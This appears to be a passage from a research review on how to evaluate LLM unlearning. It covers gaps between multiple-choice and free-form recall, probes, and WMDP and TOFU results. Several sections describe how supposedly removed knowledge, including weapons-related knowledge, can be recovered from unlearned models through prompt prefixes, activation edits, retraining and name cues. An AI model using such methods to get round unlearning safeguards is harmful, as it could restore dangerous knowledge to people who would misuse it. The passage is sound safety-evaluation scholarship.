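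In a more useful follow-up experiment, Feng and colleagues overfitted a small Llama model to the WMDP biology test and used it to find a prefix, again from only a handful of questions. When they put the prefix in front of questions for the original model, which had been neither overfitted nor unlearned, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prefix can inject knowledge. The prefix might instead have helped a small model make better use of what it knew, and a test on unrelated questions would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a similar rise in an unlearned model can't be taken as a sign that unlearning had hidden the answers.

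Extra training raises the same problem. Feng and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 fictitious authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on between 100 and 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. If the training and test questions covered different authors, the model can't have learned the facts it was tested on, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written. A model that seems to relearn forgotten facts after training on the retain set may also have only picked up such patterns.

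The models in *Deep Ignorance* provide an even stricter check, because filtering removed most of the relevant material before training. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 separate questions to find a change to a filtered model's internal activations that would push it towards correct answers. The change worked surprisingly well on multiple choice, but not on the cloze version. The researchers suggest that the model had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

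They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to include false information, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers. The models' scores on the dangerous-biology tests often went up. False papers shouldn't teach correct facts, so the models had probably become better at using cues in the questions to pick answers.

Some of the recovery on WMDP's cybersecurity questions may have a similar cause. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looked at 28 questions after an attempt to restore an unlearned model's knowledge. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, and in one of the other seven (14%). The comparison proves little with so few questions, but some of them are plainly guessable. One asks what a software tool's "max_len" flag is for, and the answer is that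 it sets the maximum length of an input.

Another way to check a recovered choice is to have the model explain it. In a small 2026 experiment on unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, editing the models' activations raised WMDP accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9% in the model unlearned with RMU, and from 34.3% to 57.9% in one unlearned with a variant of RMU. The experimenter then had the models explain a sample of the answers that had changed. Only 40% of the explanations from the RMU model, and 47% from the variant, supported the correct choice. The rest contradicted it, made no sense, or offered no support for it.

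Even for questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, the explanations supported the choice only 60% to 63% of the time. Unlearning had damaged the models' explanations in general, so a bad explanation doesn't prove that a choice was a guess. The recovered answers still look worse than the answers that were correct all along, but by roughly 15 to 25 percentage points, much less than the headline figure suggests.

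Feng and colleagues propose two principles for better tests. "Minimal information injection" means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. "Downstream task awareness" means that it should cover the ways people will use the model, including free generation. They want researchers to limit and disclose how much information a test can add, and to report results for each question format separately. They also recommend tests for memorised text as a demanding extra check. A model that passes such a test almost certainly has the information, but a model that fails may still have it.

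### What a model without the facts would score

Even with all these controls, the resulting number is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers who claim unlearning should name a reference model and explain how they made it. If retraining is too expensive, they should use the best available substitute.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are the closest thing to a retrained reference for WMDP. Their results suggest that, on the full set of biology questions, the right target for a model of that size and training is about 40%, rather than the 25% expected from guessing. A stronger model would probably have a higher target, since it could work out more of the answers from general biology and the options.

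The target also depends on what the developer is trying to remove. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether WMDP's unlearning documents cover the benchmark's questions by searching them for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one of these words appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model could therefore lose everything it had learned from these documents and still answer many of the questions correctly.

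The comparison can mislead even with a proper reference. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the fictional authors in TOFU from an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The unlearned model and the reference gave similar probabilities to paraphrases of the right answers. But their probabilities for the original wording differed, and the unlearned model could still reproduce the forgotten answers in full.

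Khan and colleagues also compared accuracy with activations in the 170 unlearned models that still did well on the retain set. They found that 132 were closer to the reference in accuracy than the original model had been, but 159 of the 170 were farther from it in their activations on the forget set. Almost any change to a model's weights moves its activations, so the greater distance doesn't show that the facts were still there. It does show that most of these models moved closer to the reference in accuracy without coming to resemble it internally.

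## Why the right option can still win

After refusal training on GEMMU, Qwen3-VL-8B often failed to state facts that it could still pick from a list. A likely reason is that choosing from a list is easier than stating the answer.

### Fewer rivals to beat

Suppose a model always gives its most probable reply. To state that Marta Oduya grew up in Trieste, it has to give "Trieste" a higher probability than every other reply, including "Genoa" and "I don't know". To choose Trieste from a list that also includes Genoa, Bari and Naples, it only has to rank Trieste above those three.

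The effect of unlearning is easiest to follow in log-probabilities. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and each step down of 1 makes a reply about 2.7 times less likely. Let $s_i$ be the log-probability of option $i$ before unlearning and $d_i$ the amount it loses. The right option $r$ still wins if, for every other option $j$ on the list,

$$s_r - d_r > s_j - d_j, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad d_r - d_j < s_r - s_j.$$

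The right option can therefore lose a lot of log-probability and still win, as long as it loses no more than the other options do, plus less than its original lead over them. Free generation is stricter, because $s_r - d_r$ has to exceed the log-probability of every other possible reply, and refusal training makes a refusal a very likely reply.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Reply | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Loss | Probability after |
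|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trieste (right) | −1 | −7 | 6 | 0.09% |
| Genoa (best listed rival) | −6 | −9 | 3 | 0.01% |
| "I don't know" | very low | −0.3 | none | 74% |

Trieste loses twice as much as Genoa, but it started 5 ahead and finishes 2 ahead, so it is still about seven times as likely. The model picks it from the list every time. The same model answers the open question with "I don't know", and even a tester who sampled its replies at random would see Trieste only about once in 1,100 tries.

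Refusal training could leave the ranking completely untouched. Suppose it raises the probability of a refusal from near zero to $\rho$ and shrinks every other reply in proportion. Each old answer then has $1-\rho$ times its former probability, so all of them lose the same amount:

$$d_i = -\log(1-\rho).$$

The loss is 1.35 when $\rho$ is 74% and 6.9 when $\rho$ is 99.9%, but $d_r - d_j$ is zero in both cases. Real training won't shrink everything so evenly, though nothing in its loss pushes Trieste down relative to Genoa.

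Gradient ascent and NPO do push the right answer down directly. Its rivals may fall with it, since "grew up in Genoa" shares most of its words with "grew up in Trieste", but the right answer will usually lose more. If Trieste lost more than 8 in the example while Genoa still lost 3, Genoa would win. If the right answer fell behind all three rivals on enough questions, accuracy would drop below the 25% expected by chance. The same arithmetic can therefore produce a gap, no gap, or accuracy below chance.

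The ranking argument assumes that the model scores the answers the same way whether or not the prompt lists them. That assumption often fails, but the argument can first be tested with prompts that don't list the answers.

### Answers that stay probable but go unsaid

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reports both what unlearned models wrote and how probable the right answers still were. The experiments used Llama-2-7B and a forget set of ten fictitious authors from TOFU. The probabilities in the table are averages per token. The last column is TOFU's truth ratio, where a lower number means a stronger preference for the truth.

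| Model | ROUGE-L | Probability of the right answer | False answers relative to true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.396 | 14.6% | 0.66 |
| Refusal training with a retain-set term | 0.366 | 87.1% | 0.56 |
| WHP | 0.968 | 80.7% | 0.51 |

The refusal-trained model shows slightly less knowledge of the authors in its replies than the reference model, which was never trained on those authors. But it still gives each token of the right answer a probability of 87%, six times the reference model's figure. With no options in the prompt, it also favors true answers over false ones more strongly than the reference model does.

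WHP, named after the 2023 paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, contrasts with refusal training. In this version, the researchers train a copy of the model further on the forget set, see which tokens the copy favours, and lower those tokens' probabilities in the original. The right answer ends up less probable than after refusal training, yet the model repeats it almost word for word. WHP weakens the answer a little without putting anything specific in its place, while refusal training leaves the answer stronger but adds a competing response.

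An average of 87% per token may seem too high for an answer that the model doesn't give. But a refusal only has to win at the first token. If an answer has 20 tokens, and the first has a probability of 10% while each of the others has 98%, the average comes to about 87%. The model would begin with "I" and never reach the rest. (A ROUGE-L of 0.366 is also too high for a model that always refuses, so it probably refused some questions and answered others in full.)

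The difference narrows but remains when the questions are reworded. After refusal training, the right answer's probability falls to 65.4%, still well above the reference's 12.3%, but ROUGE-L is lower, at 0.278 compared with 0.358. This experiment provides most of the support for the ranking argument about refusal training on fine-tuned facts. The right answer is still probable and still ranks above false answers, but the model often doesn't say it.

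Facts can also survive in this way when nobody has tried to remove them. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained one version of the model on the same sentence about each fact, repeated in two formats, and another on 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases and questions. After the twentieth fact, the first version answered 1% of the questions about earlier facts correctly, and the second answered 46%.

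The researchers then checked the log-probability of a standard sentence stating each fact. They measured how much remained of its increase from before the model learned the fact to immediately afterwards. With repeated sentences, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases (counting each fact separately in each of three training runs). In those cases, a median of 69% of that increase remained.

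Because the scale is logarithmic, a sentence that keeps 69% of its gain can still have become much less likely. If learning had raised a sentence's log-probability by 10, losing 31% of that would make the sentence about 22 times less likely than at its peak, but still about 1,000 times as likely as before the model learned it.

Of 327 wrong answers about those facts, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later, which fits the idea of a competitor. In a follow-up experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more, varying the training for each stage separately. Accuracy on the first fact was 8% to 9% when they taught the later facts with repeated sentences, and 44% to 48% when they used varied examples. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference.

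Stronger competitors would produce this result, but so would greater damage. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the repeated sentences changed the model's weights more than the varied examples did, and even the varied examples lowered its score on a small general benchmark from 81.0% to 62.3%. Part of the surviving 69% may also not be specific to these facts, since training on odd statements might make any odd statement more likely. Testing the model on invented sentences it had never seen would show how large that part is. Applying the result to unlearning is an inference, because these facts faded by accident and nobody gave the model a multiple-choice test.

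### Recognising more than they can recall

Models that have not been through unlearning also do better when they only have to compare two possibilities. Orhan (2023) tested this in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, using a method that amounts to the ranking condition. The models trained on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, seeing each one to three times. In the recognition test, a model was counted as correct if its loss was lower on a studied sentence than on another sentence, called a foil. In the recall test, the model saw the first half of a sentence and had to write the second half.

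One reading was enough for very high recognition in almost every model, even when the foil was the same sentence with one word replaced by a synonym. Near-perfect recall of ordinary sentences generally took three readings.

The difference between recall and recognition was largest when GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, continued training on news articles. Recall of the studied sentences dropped steeply within about ten updates, while recognition held up much better. For strings of random words, recall fell to chance within those ten updates, but the model retained enough information to tell studied strings from unstudied ones.

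The exception was when the foils for random words were ordinary English sentences, and recognition fell more sharply. Training on news makes ordinary sentences more probable, so the rival's loss in the ranking condition was negative. The model's memory of the random words was the same in both tests, and only the foils differed. Unlearning can also raise or lower the probability of wrong options, so a multiple-choice score after unlearning must depend on them in the same way.

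Orhan's test measures memory for exact wording, which is not quite the same as knowing a fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the answer and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question. By this measure, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they still failed to recall about a quarter to a third.

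The definitions account for some of that difference. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model passed all four other tests. Those four included questions in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first show and which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

Comparing the two question directions is fairer because the same standard applies to both. Among stored facts, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order. When the options were listed, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and easier for nine. The wrong options might have been easier to eliminate in reversed questions, though Calderon and colleagues matched them to the right answers by type and theme.

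Letting reasoning models think before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. Showing a model the answer as an option is therefore only one of several ways to bring out a fact it doesn't state at once. This means an unlearned model may already have had a gap between recognition and recall before unlearning, so a fair test has to measure how much that gap grew.

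### What printing the options changes

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes models that could state an answer but sometimes failed to pick it from a list of options. Listing the options must therefore do more than remove competitors, because an answer that outranks every other possible reply would also outrank the three wrong options.

A model trained on "A is B" tends to fail when asked what B is, a problem called the reversal curse. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on invented celebrities. The training sentences always put the name first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description first for others. They then asked for the name or the description, both as an open question and with four options to choose from. Each range covers the six models, and the score for an open answer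 is the share of reference words it contains.

| Order in training | Question asks for | Open answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Name | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Description | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |
| Description first | Name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The second row is an extreme case of recognition without recall. The models almost never produce the director's name but pick it from the list about two thirds to three quarters of the time. Shortcuts in the options are an unlikely cause, because each wrong option was the name of another celebrity from the same training set and the right answer to a different question.

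The last row shows the opposite pattern. The models produce the name nearly every time but do no better than guessing when they have to pick it from four options.

Lin and colleagues explain both rows by a tendency to start from names. Given the list, a model retrieves what it learned about each person named. This works if it learned the facts name first, because the list replaces one question that goes from description to name with four that go from name to description. If it learned them description first, it can't retrieve the descriptions from the names, and it doesn't recall the name directly from the description, even though it does so when there are no options.

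To check this, the researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Even when the question contained only a description, 70% to 97% of the recalled facts began with a name. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed a symphony called "Abyssal Melodies", but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another name on the list, had composed it, and then chose Pendleton. What a model writes before an answer may not reflect how it reaches the answer, but the researchers also traced the influence of individual words inside the network and say this supports the same explanation.

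So the ranking condition still holds for any one prompt, but $s$ and $d$ have to be measured with that prompt, and figures from the open question can't be reused for the list. This matters for unlearning because the training usually lowers the answer's score only after an open question. The drop may be 6 there and close to 0 when the options are shown. In that case the right option wins because training barely changed its score on that prompt, and the size of its original lead hardly matters.

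Listing the options doesn't always help. In the first row of the table, where the questions go from a person's name to a fact about them, printing the options lowered the models' scores by 17 to 30 points. Many unlearning benchmarks use questions in this direction.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) comes closer to showing what happens when a model is trained in one format and tested in another. Guo, Syed and colleagues mostly edited facts, which means replacing the old answer with a new one, but they chose the replacements so that both answers would appear on the multiple-choice list. They trained three open models to finish the sentence "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of" with the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. Then they asked about the same athletes in a multiple-choice question listing football, baseball, basketball and golf.

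They compared edits made at different places in the network:

- **Fact lookup.** These are layers in which the model's activations for an athlete's name come to contain the sport. The researchers found them by training a small classifier, or probe, to read the sport from each layer, and looking for the layers where its accuracy rose quickly.
- **Output tracing.** This approach selects the parts with the greatest measurable effect on the final answer. According to Guo and colleagues, these tend to be the parts that turn a stored sport into the next word.
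- **The whole network.** Here the training could change any weight.

Only the fact-lookup edits carried over to multiple choice to any meaningful extent. With those edits, the models chose the new sport more often than with any other edits, by more than 40%. When the researchers reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf, the location of the edit made much less difference.

The sports' ranking in the open sentence can't explain why the other edits failed. Training had put the new sport ahead of the old one there, so if the list merely removed competitors, the new sport should have won again. The old sport must have gained on the new one when the prompt changed. One plausible reason, which Guo and colleagues favour, is that the edits altered the last step, from the stored sport to the word after "plays the sport of", and that choosing a letter from a list uses other parts of the network.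 They also found that edits outside the lookup layers changed a larger share of the weights that extract the answer.

### Names in the prompt as cues

A prompt can bring out a fact without containing the answer, for instance by naming things the model associates with the fact. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) tested how much such names matter after unlearning. They removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books, and separately of US senators, from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights.

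They first drew a network for each subject, linking people, places and objects that appear together in the source text. Then they scored each prompt $x$ by the names in it:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}.$$

Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt mentions $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between $n$ and the nearest central figure. A prompt that mentions Harry Potter and a minor character two links away, once each, scores $1 + 0.85^2$, or about 1.72. Prompts score higher when they mention more names, or names closer to a central figure.

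They compared KL minimisation, a form of gradient ascent they call GA+KL, with a version of WHP that trains the model to continue forget-set text with generic words. For each subject, they took 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts, had a language model rewrite them with more or fewer names, and compared the factual share of the replies.

| Rewrite | After WHP | After KL minimisation |
|---|---|---|
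| More connected names | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Fewer connected names | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

With WHP, extra names helped the model and removing them hurt it. With KL minimisation, both effects were reversed.

Shah and colleagues take this as evidence of two kinds of unlearning. WHP teaches the model to say something else but leaves the links between names and facts in place, so each extra name gives the model another way to reach the facts. Gradient ascent damages those links. A well-connected character appears in many of the passages to be forgotten, and each passage adds to the damage to the weights that many facts about that character share. Naming the character then makes the model draw on the most damaged part of its knowledge.

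The second column may have a simpler explanation. Gradient ascent on Harry Potter text may have taught the model to produce bad output whenever a prompt looks like Harry Potter text. Without the names, the prompt looks ordinary, so the model replies normally. On this view, the recovery from 0.37 to 0.62 would suggest that some knowledge had survived and that the names had been blocking it. Shah and colleagues describe KL minimisation as closer to real erasure, but erasure would not easily explain why a score rises when the cues are removed.

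The rewrites also changed more than the number of names. In one original prompt, Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during the battle. The rewritten version names the spell, two of the friends, the place and the battle. A model could produce a more factual reply just by repeating those details, which would account for some of the rise under WHP. In the printed instructions, the judge models are given only the reply, without the prompt or a right answer, and are asked what percentage of it is factual. A true statement unrelated to the prompt would therefore count as recall.

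Copying can't explain the reversal, because it should raise the factual share under both methods. But other results in the same work fit the reversal badly. Before any rewriting, high-scoring prompts did better than low-scoring ones after KL minimisation (0.37 against 0.13), the opposite of what a negative relationship between score and recall predicts. Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest scores on average, and they raised recall after KL minimisation by 5 to 17 percentage points for every model on both subjects. The experiment shows that wording strongly affects what an unlearned model gets right. The claim that the direction of this effect depends on the method needs a cleaner test, with prompts that add names but no facts about the answer.

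If the reversal does hold, it limits what anyone can infer from testing a model with a list of options. Printing the options also adds forget-set words to the prompt, which could help a model unlearned with refusals or substitute text find the fact, but make a model unlearned with gradient ascent do worse. On GEMMU, LLaVA seems to have done worse in this way after gradient difference, when it stopped producing usable text about the forgotten concepts.

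### Traces inside the network

If a list or a cue brings back a fact, some information about it must still be in the weights. Wang and colleagues looked for this information in a model that had been unlearned with gradient ascent. For each layer, they calculated where the first important token of the right answer would rank if the model had to answer at that point. The token rose quickly in rank in the middle layers and was still near the top at the last layer.

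They conclude that the middle layers still store the fact. However, the token's high final rank suggests that this model hadn't hidden the answer very well. On the ten-author forget set, their gradient-ascent model still had a ROUGE-L of 0.73. A plausible word might also rise in rank through the same layers in a model that never learned the fact, so the curve needs to be compared with one from a retrained reference model.

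The probes in *Mechanistic Unlearning* provide better evidence. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes, so the probes could not have learned those athletes' sports in training. After edits based on output tracing, the probes' accuracy at identifying the old sport from the early layers peaked at almost 100%, compared with about a third for guessing among the three possible sports. The probes identified the old sport least often after fact-lookup edits.

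The retraining results are consistent with the probe results. When the researchers retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half, models edited using output tracing regained up to 63% of their lost accuracy, while those with fact-lookup edits regained only about 20%. The output-tracing edits also left the old sport in the early layers and failed to carry over to multiple choice. The models therefore probably used the information in the early layers to choose from the list, although the probes show only that it was available.

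A probe trained on the forgotten material is much harder to interpret. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed whole classes, such as aeroplanes, from image classifiers and trained a new final layer on the full data, including the forgotten class. They also trained a new final layer in the same way for a classifier retrained from scratch without that class. These are the results for one forgotten class in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

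| Classifier | Own accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 77.4% |

The retrained classifier reaches 77.4% without having learned the class, because features it learned from other pictures also separate aeroplanes from birds. Only the 15 points by which the unlearned classifier beats it can count as leftovers, even though the unlearned classifier appears to have kept almost everything. For one forgotten class in CIFAR-100, the retrained classifier even beat the original, 85.2% to 75.0%.

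Gao and colleagues also unlearned classes by changing the final layer alone. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to zero, while accuracy on the others stayed around 93%. The layers below the final one were unchanged, so in this case the information certainly survived.

Image classifiers always choose from a fixed list, yet these still scored zero. A model can lose the ability to pick the right option from a list if the unlearning method trains on that list. Gao and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of gradient ascent on the final layer, the weights for the forgotten class end up pointing directly away from its typical features, so the model ranks the right class last. The language models that kept choosing the right option had mostly trained on open questions.

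For Qwen's refusal training on GEMMU, the explanation is still an inference. That training included multiple-choice questions, so a failure to cover answer lists can't be the whole reason. A better fit is that the right answer stayed more probable than the other options despite the refusal training. Wang and colleagues found this pattern after refusal training on TOFU, but with a different model, facts learned through fine-tuning and no options in the prompt. Accuracy, cloze scores and ROUGE-L don't measure how much more probable the right answer was than the others. Measuring that would require the log-probabilities of all four answers before and after unlearning, with and without the list.

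## Dangerous knowledge: the gap in both directions

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The version that Li and colleagues published in 2024 has 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Some unlearned models refuse dangerous requests but choose the right options on WMDP about as often as they did before unlearning, while others score close to chance but still give some of the answers in their own words.

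### What a WMDP score measures

The most dangerous facts can't go into a public test. Li and colleagues therefore had academics and technical consultants write questions about knowledge that leads up to, is close to or forms part of those facts. They left out anything their experts considered sensitive, but kept 122 of the rejected biology questions for a private check. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the private ones. Both sets were multiple choice, however, so the check didn't test what the models would write.

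Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They don't consider a model with a high score necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

Accuracy became the standard measure largely because it is easy to use. A program can compare the model's scores for the letters A to D without a judge model or a reference answer. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects, works the same way, so researchers can report accuracy both on the material they want the model to forget and on the knowledge they want it to keep. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists how the original papers on 12 unlearning methods tested them. The seven that used WMDP to measure forgetting all relied on multiple choice alone.

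Newer work often does the same. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) judges forgetting on WMDP by accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions, and checks for damage with MMLU. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines the two WMDP accuracies into one number:

$$\text{Forget Acc} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Bio}^2 + \text{Cyber}^2}{2}}.$$

Like GEMMU's ranking, this formula gives extra credit for scores below 25%.

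The right target may be well above 25%. For biology, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* suggest about 40%. For cybersecurity, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) had people rate a sample of 128 questions, and they judged 20 of them not dangerous. If Gemma 2 9B guessed on the other 108 but kept its original 58% accuracy on those 20, it would score

$$\frac{108 \times 25\% + 20 \times 58\%}{128} \approx 30\%.$$

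The first WMDP results already gave reason not to rely on accuracy. After Li and colleagues applied LLMU to Zephyr-7B, the model could barely hold a conversation. Its score on MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the bottom of the scale. But it still picked the right option on most of the biology questions, and its accuracy on them fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%.

### More refusals, nearly the same accuracy

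*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) reports a similar gap in a model that could still write normally. Its method, OBU, is meant to stop a model from helping with attacks without making it worse at legitimate work on the same subjects.

OBU applies a form of gradient ascent to 800 passages from WMDP's cybersecurity documents. It changes only the attention output projections in the last quarter of the model's layers. These weight matrices pass the information that attention gathers from earlier words to the rest of the network.

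The method also protects the model's handling of safe requests. Ronchetti records the inputs $h$ that such requests send into each of these matrices and finds the directions that account for 95% of their squared size. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, then

$$P = I - VV^{\top}$$

removes them from any input. Training changes the matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W P$. When an input lies entirely within the protected directions, $Ph = 0$ and the output stays the same. The protected directions take up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which leaves plenty of room for unlearning.

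Ronchetti measured compliance on a separate benchmark, *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026), which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects. Ronchetti held back 519 pairs for testing and counted how often each model complied instead of refusing.

Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with the harmful requests fell from 17.92% (93 requests) to 1.54% (8 requests). Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 49.32% to 48.01%, or 26 fewer right answers out of 1,987.

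The next table covers all four models. Its compliance rates come from a different set of results in the same paper, in which the reduction for Qwen is 83%. Ronchetti doesn't explain why the two sets differ, but the reduction is large in both.

| Model | Harmful compliance | WMDP-Cyber accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
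| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusal "rather than erasing the underlying hazardous facts". The training contains no refusals and only makes technical text about attacks less likely. In a model that already refuses some harmful requests, a refusal then becomes the most likely reply. The SmolLM3 result supports this explanation. That model almost never refused before unlearning, so there was little refusal behaviour to strengthen, and the same training left its compliance unchanged.

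This explanation also fits where OBU changes the model. OBU leaves the first three quarters of the layers unchanged, so any facts the model retrieves there are still available when it chooses a letter. Refusals also can't lower accuracy under letter scoring.

The accuracy doesn't seem to depend on the protection for safe requests. Ronchetti also trained Qwen without that protection, and compliance fell to 4.24% while accuracy stayed at 47.26%. Gradient ascent on the late layers was enough to produce the gap.

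However, the compliance test and the accuracy test cover different material. Kale and Harris label only 302 of their 2,583 pairs as cybersecurity, and other large groups concern social engineering and disinformation. So the results don't show that Qwen can no longer state the facts it still picks from a list. They do make it more likely that Qwen became more prone to refuse in general. If the 519 test pairs have the same mix, about 61 carry the cybersecurity label, but Qwen stopped complying with 85 requests. Forgetting facts about hacking wouldn't explain why it refused requests on other subjects, though some other labels may overlap with hacking.

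Accuracy could also have stayed high because the training text left out many of the tested facts. *SHRED* found that WMDP's cybersecurity documents cover its questions poorly, and Ronchetti cut each passage off after 128 tokens.

Granite is the only model in the table whose WMDP accuracy fell sharply, and its MMLU accuracy fell too, by 20 points. Ronchetti notes that every large drop in WMDP accuracy came with a drop on MMLU, so none of these runs removed the cybersecurity facts without harming general performance.

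The same paper also contains a gap in the other direction. A second version of OBU skips training and calculates a change to the weights directly, removing the main directions in the activations that the attack passages produce. With its weakest protection for safe requests, this version lowered Gemma's WMDP accuracy from 41.1% to 35.0%, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 30.6% to 42.0%. A ranking by accuracy would count this as progress, although the model had become more willing to help. (Complying isn't the same as giving a correct answer, so the extra replies may have been useless.)

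### Equal accuracy, different answers

Fan and colleagues compared 12 unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, mostly using Llama-3 8B Instruct. They asked the questions with and without answer options and scored the free-form answers by entailment.

One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "Marta Oduya spent her childhood in Trieste" entails "Marta Oduya grew up in Trieste", but "Marta Oduya grew up in Genoa" doesn't. Researchers usually make this judgment with a separate model trained on pairs of sentences.

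The entailment score measures how far an unlearned model's answers agree with the facts in the original model's answers, which Fan and colleagues treat as correct. A high score means the unlearned model can still supply the information. The researchers also put a few sample answers in the prompt to show the model the right format, so that correct answers wouldn't lose marks for being in an unusual form.

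The score avoids ROUGE-L's dependence on phrasing, but it measures agreement with the original model, which isn't knowledge of the fact if that model was wrong. Gibberish also entails nothing, so a broken model can score zero, just like one that has lost only the dangerous facts.

The methods fall into three families:

- Divergence methods, such as gradient difference and NPO, make the forget-set text less likely.
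- Representation methods, such as RMU, disrupt the model's internal activations for that text.
- Rejection methods train the model to refuse. One of them uses DPO, the preference training from which NPO derives, with a refusal as the preferred answer.

Rejection methods look weak on multiple choice because the models keep more of their accuracy than under the other two approaches. Their entailment scores vary much more, with DPO lowest, so some of these models no longer state answers that they can still pick from a list. OBU's gap on Qwen runs in the same direction. Fan and colleagues think the poor accuracy results are a main reason researchers seldom use rejection methods.

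NPO lowered Llama's accuracy to 28% and RMU lowered it to 27%, a difference too small to matter with 1,273 questions. But Fan and colleagues report that methods with the same accuracy, including these two, can have very different entailment scores.

They traced part of the difference to the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. The model turns a logit $z_i$ into a probability by

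$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

According to Fan and colleagues, NPO makes a model forget by collapsing its logits, which damages its ability to write. Lowering every logit by the same amount would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so NPO must also have shrunk the gaps between tokens' logits or changed their order, making sensible words less likely relative to nonsense.

Letter scoring can't detect whether a model would write nonsense. Suppose two models both give D a slightly higher logit than B, the right answer. In one model, the four answer letters rank above every other token. In the other, a meaningless token ranks above all four, so the model would write nonsense. The test records the same wrong choice for both.

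Such a difference is plausible because NPO trains directly on the output probabilities and RMU doesn't. Fan and colleagues find that RMU generally does better than NPO at preserving a model's ability to write, although a model trained with RMU can also produce nonsense on the forgotten subject.

### What can lie behind a low score

In one example from Fan and colleagues, the NPO and RMU versions of Llama both chose the wrong option, D, for a question the original model had answered differently. The standard test counted both as having forgotten the answer. But when the researchers let them write a reply, both produced nonsense instead of a valid choice, so the wrong letter was poor evidence of what either model retained.

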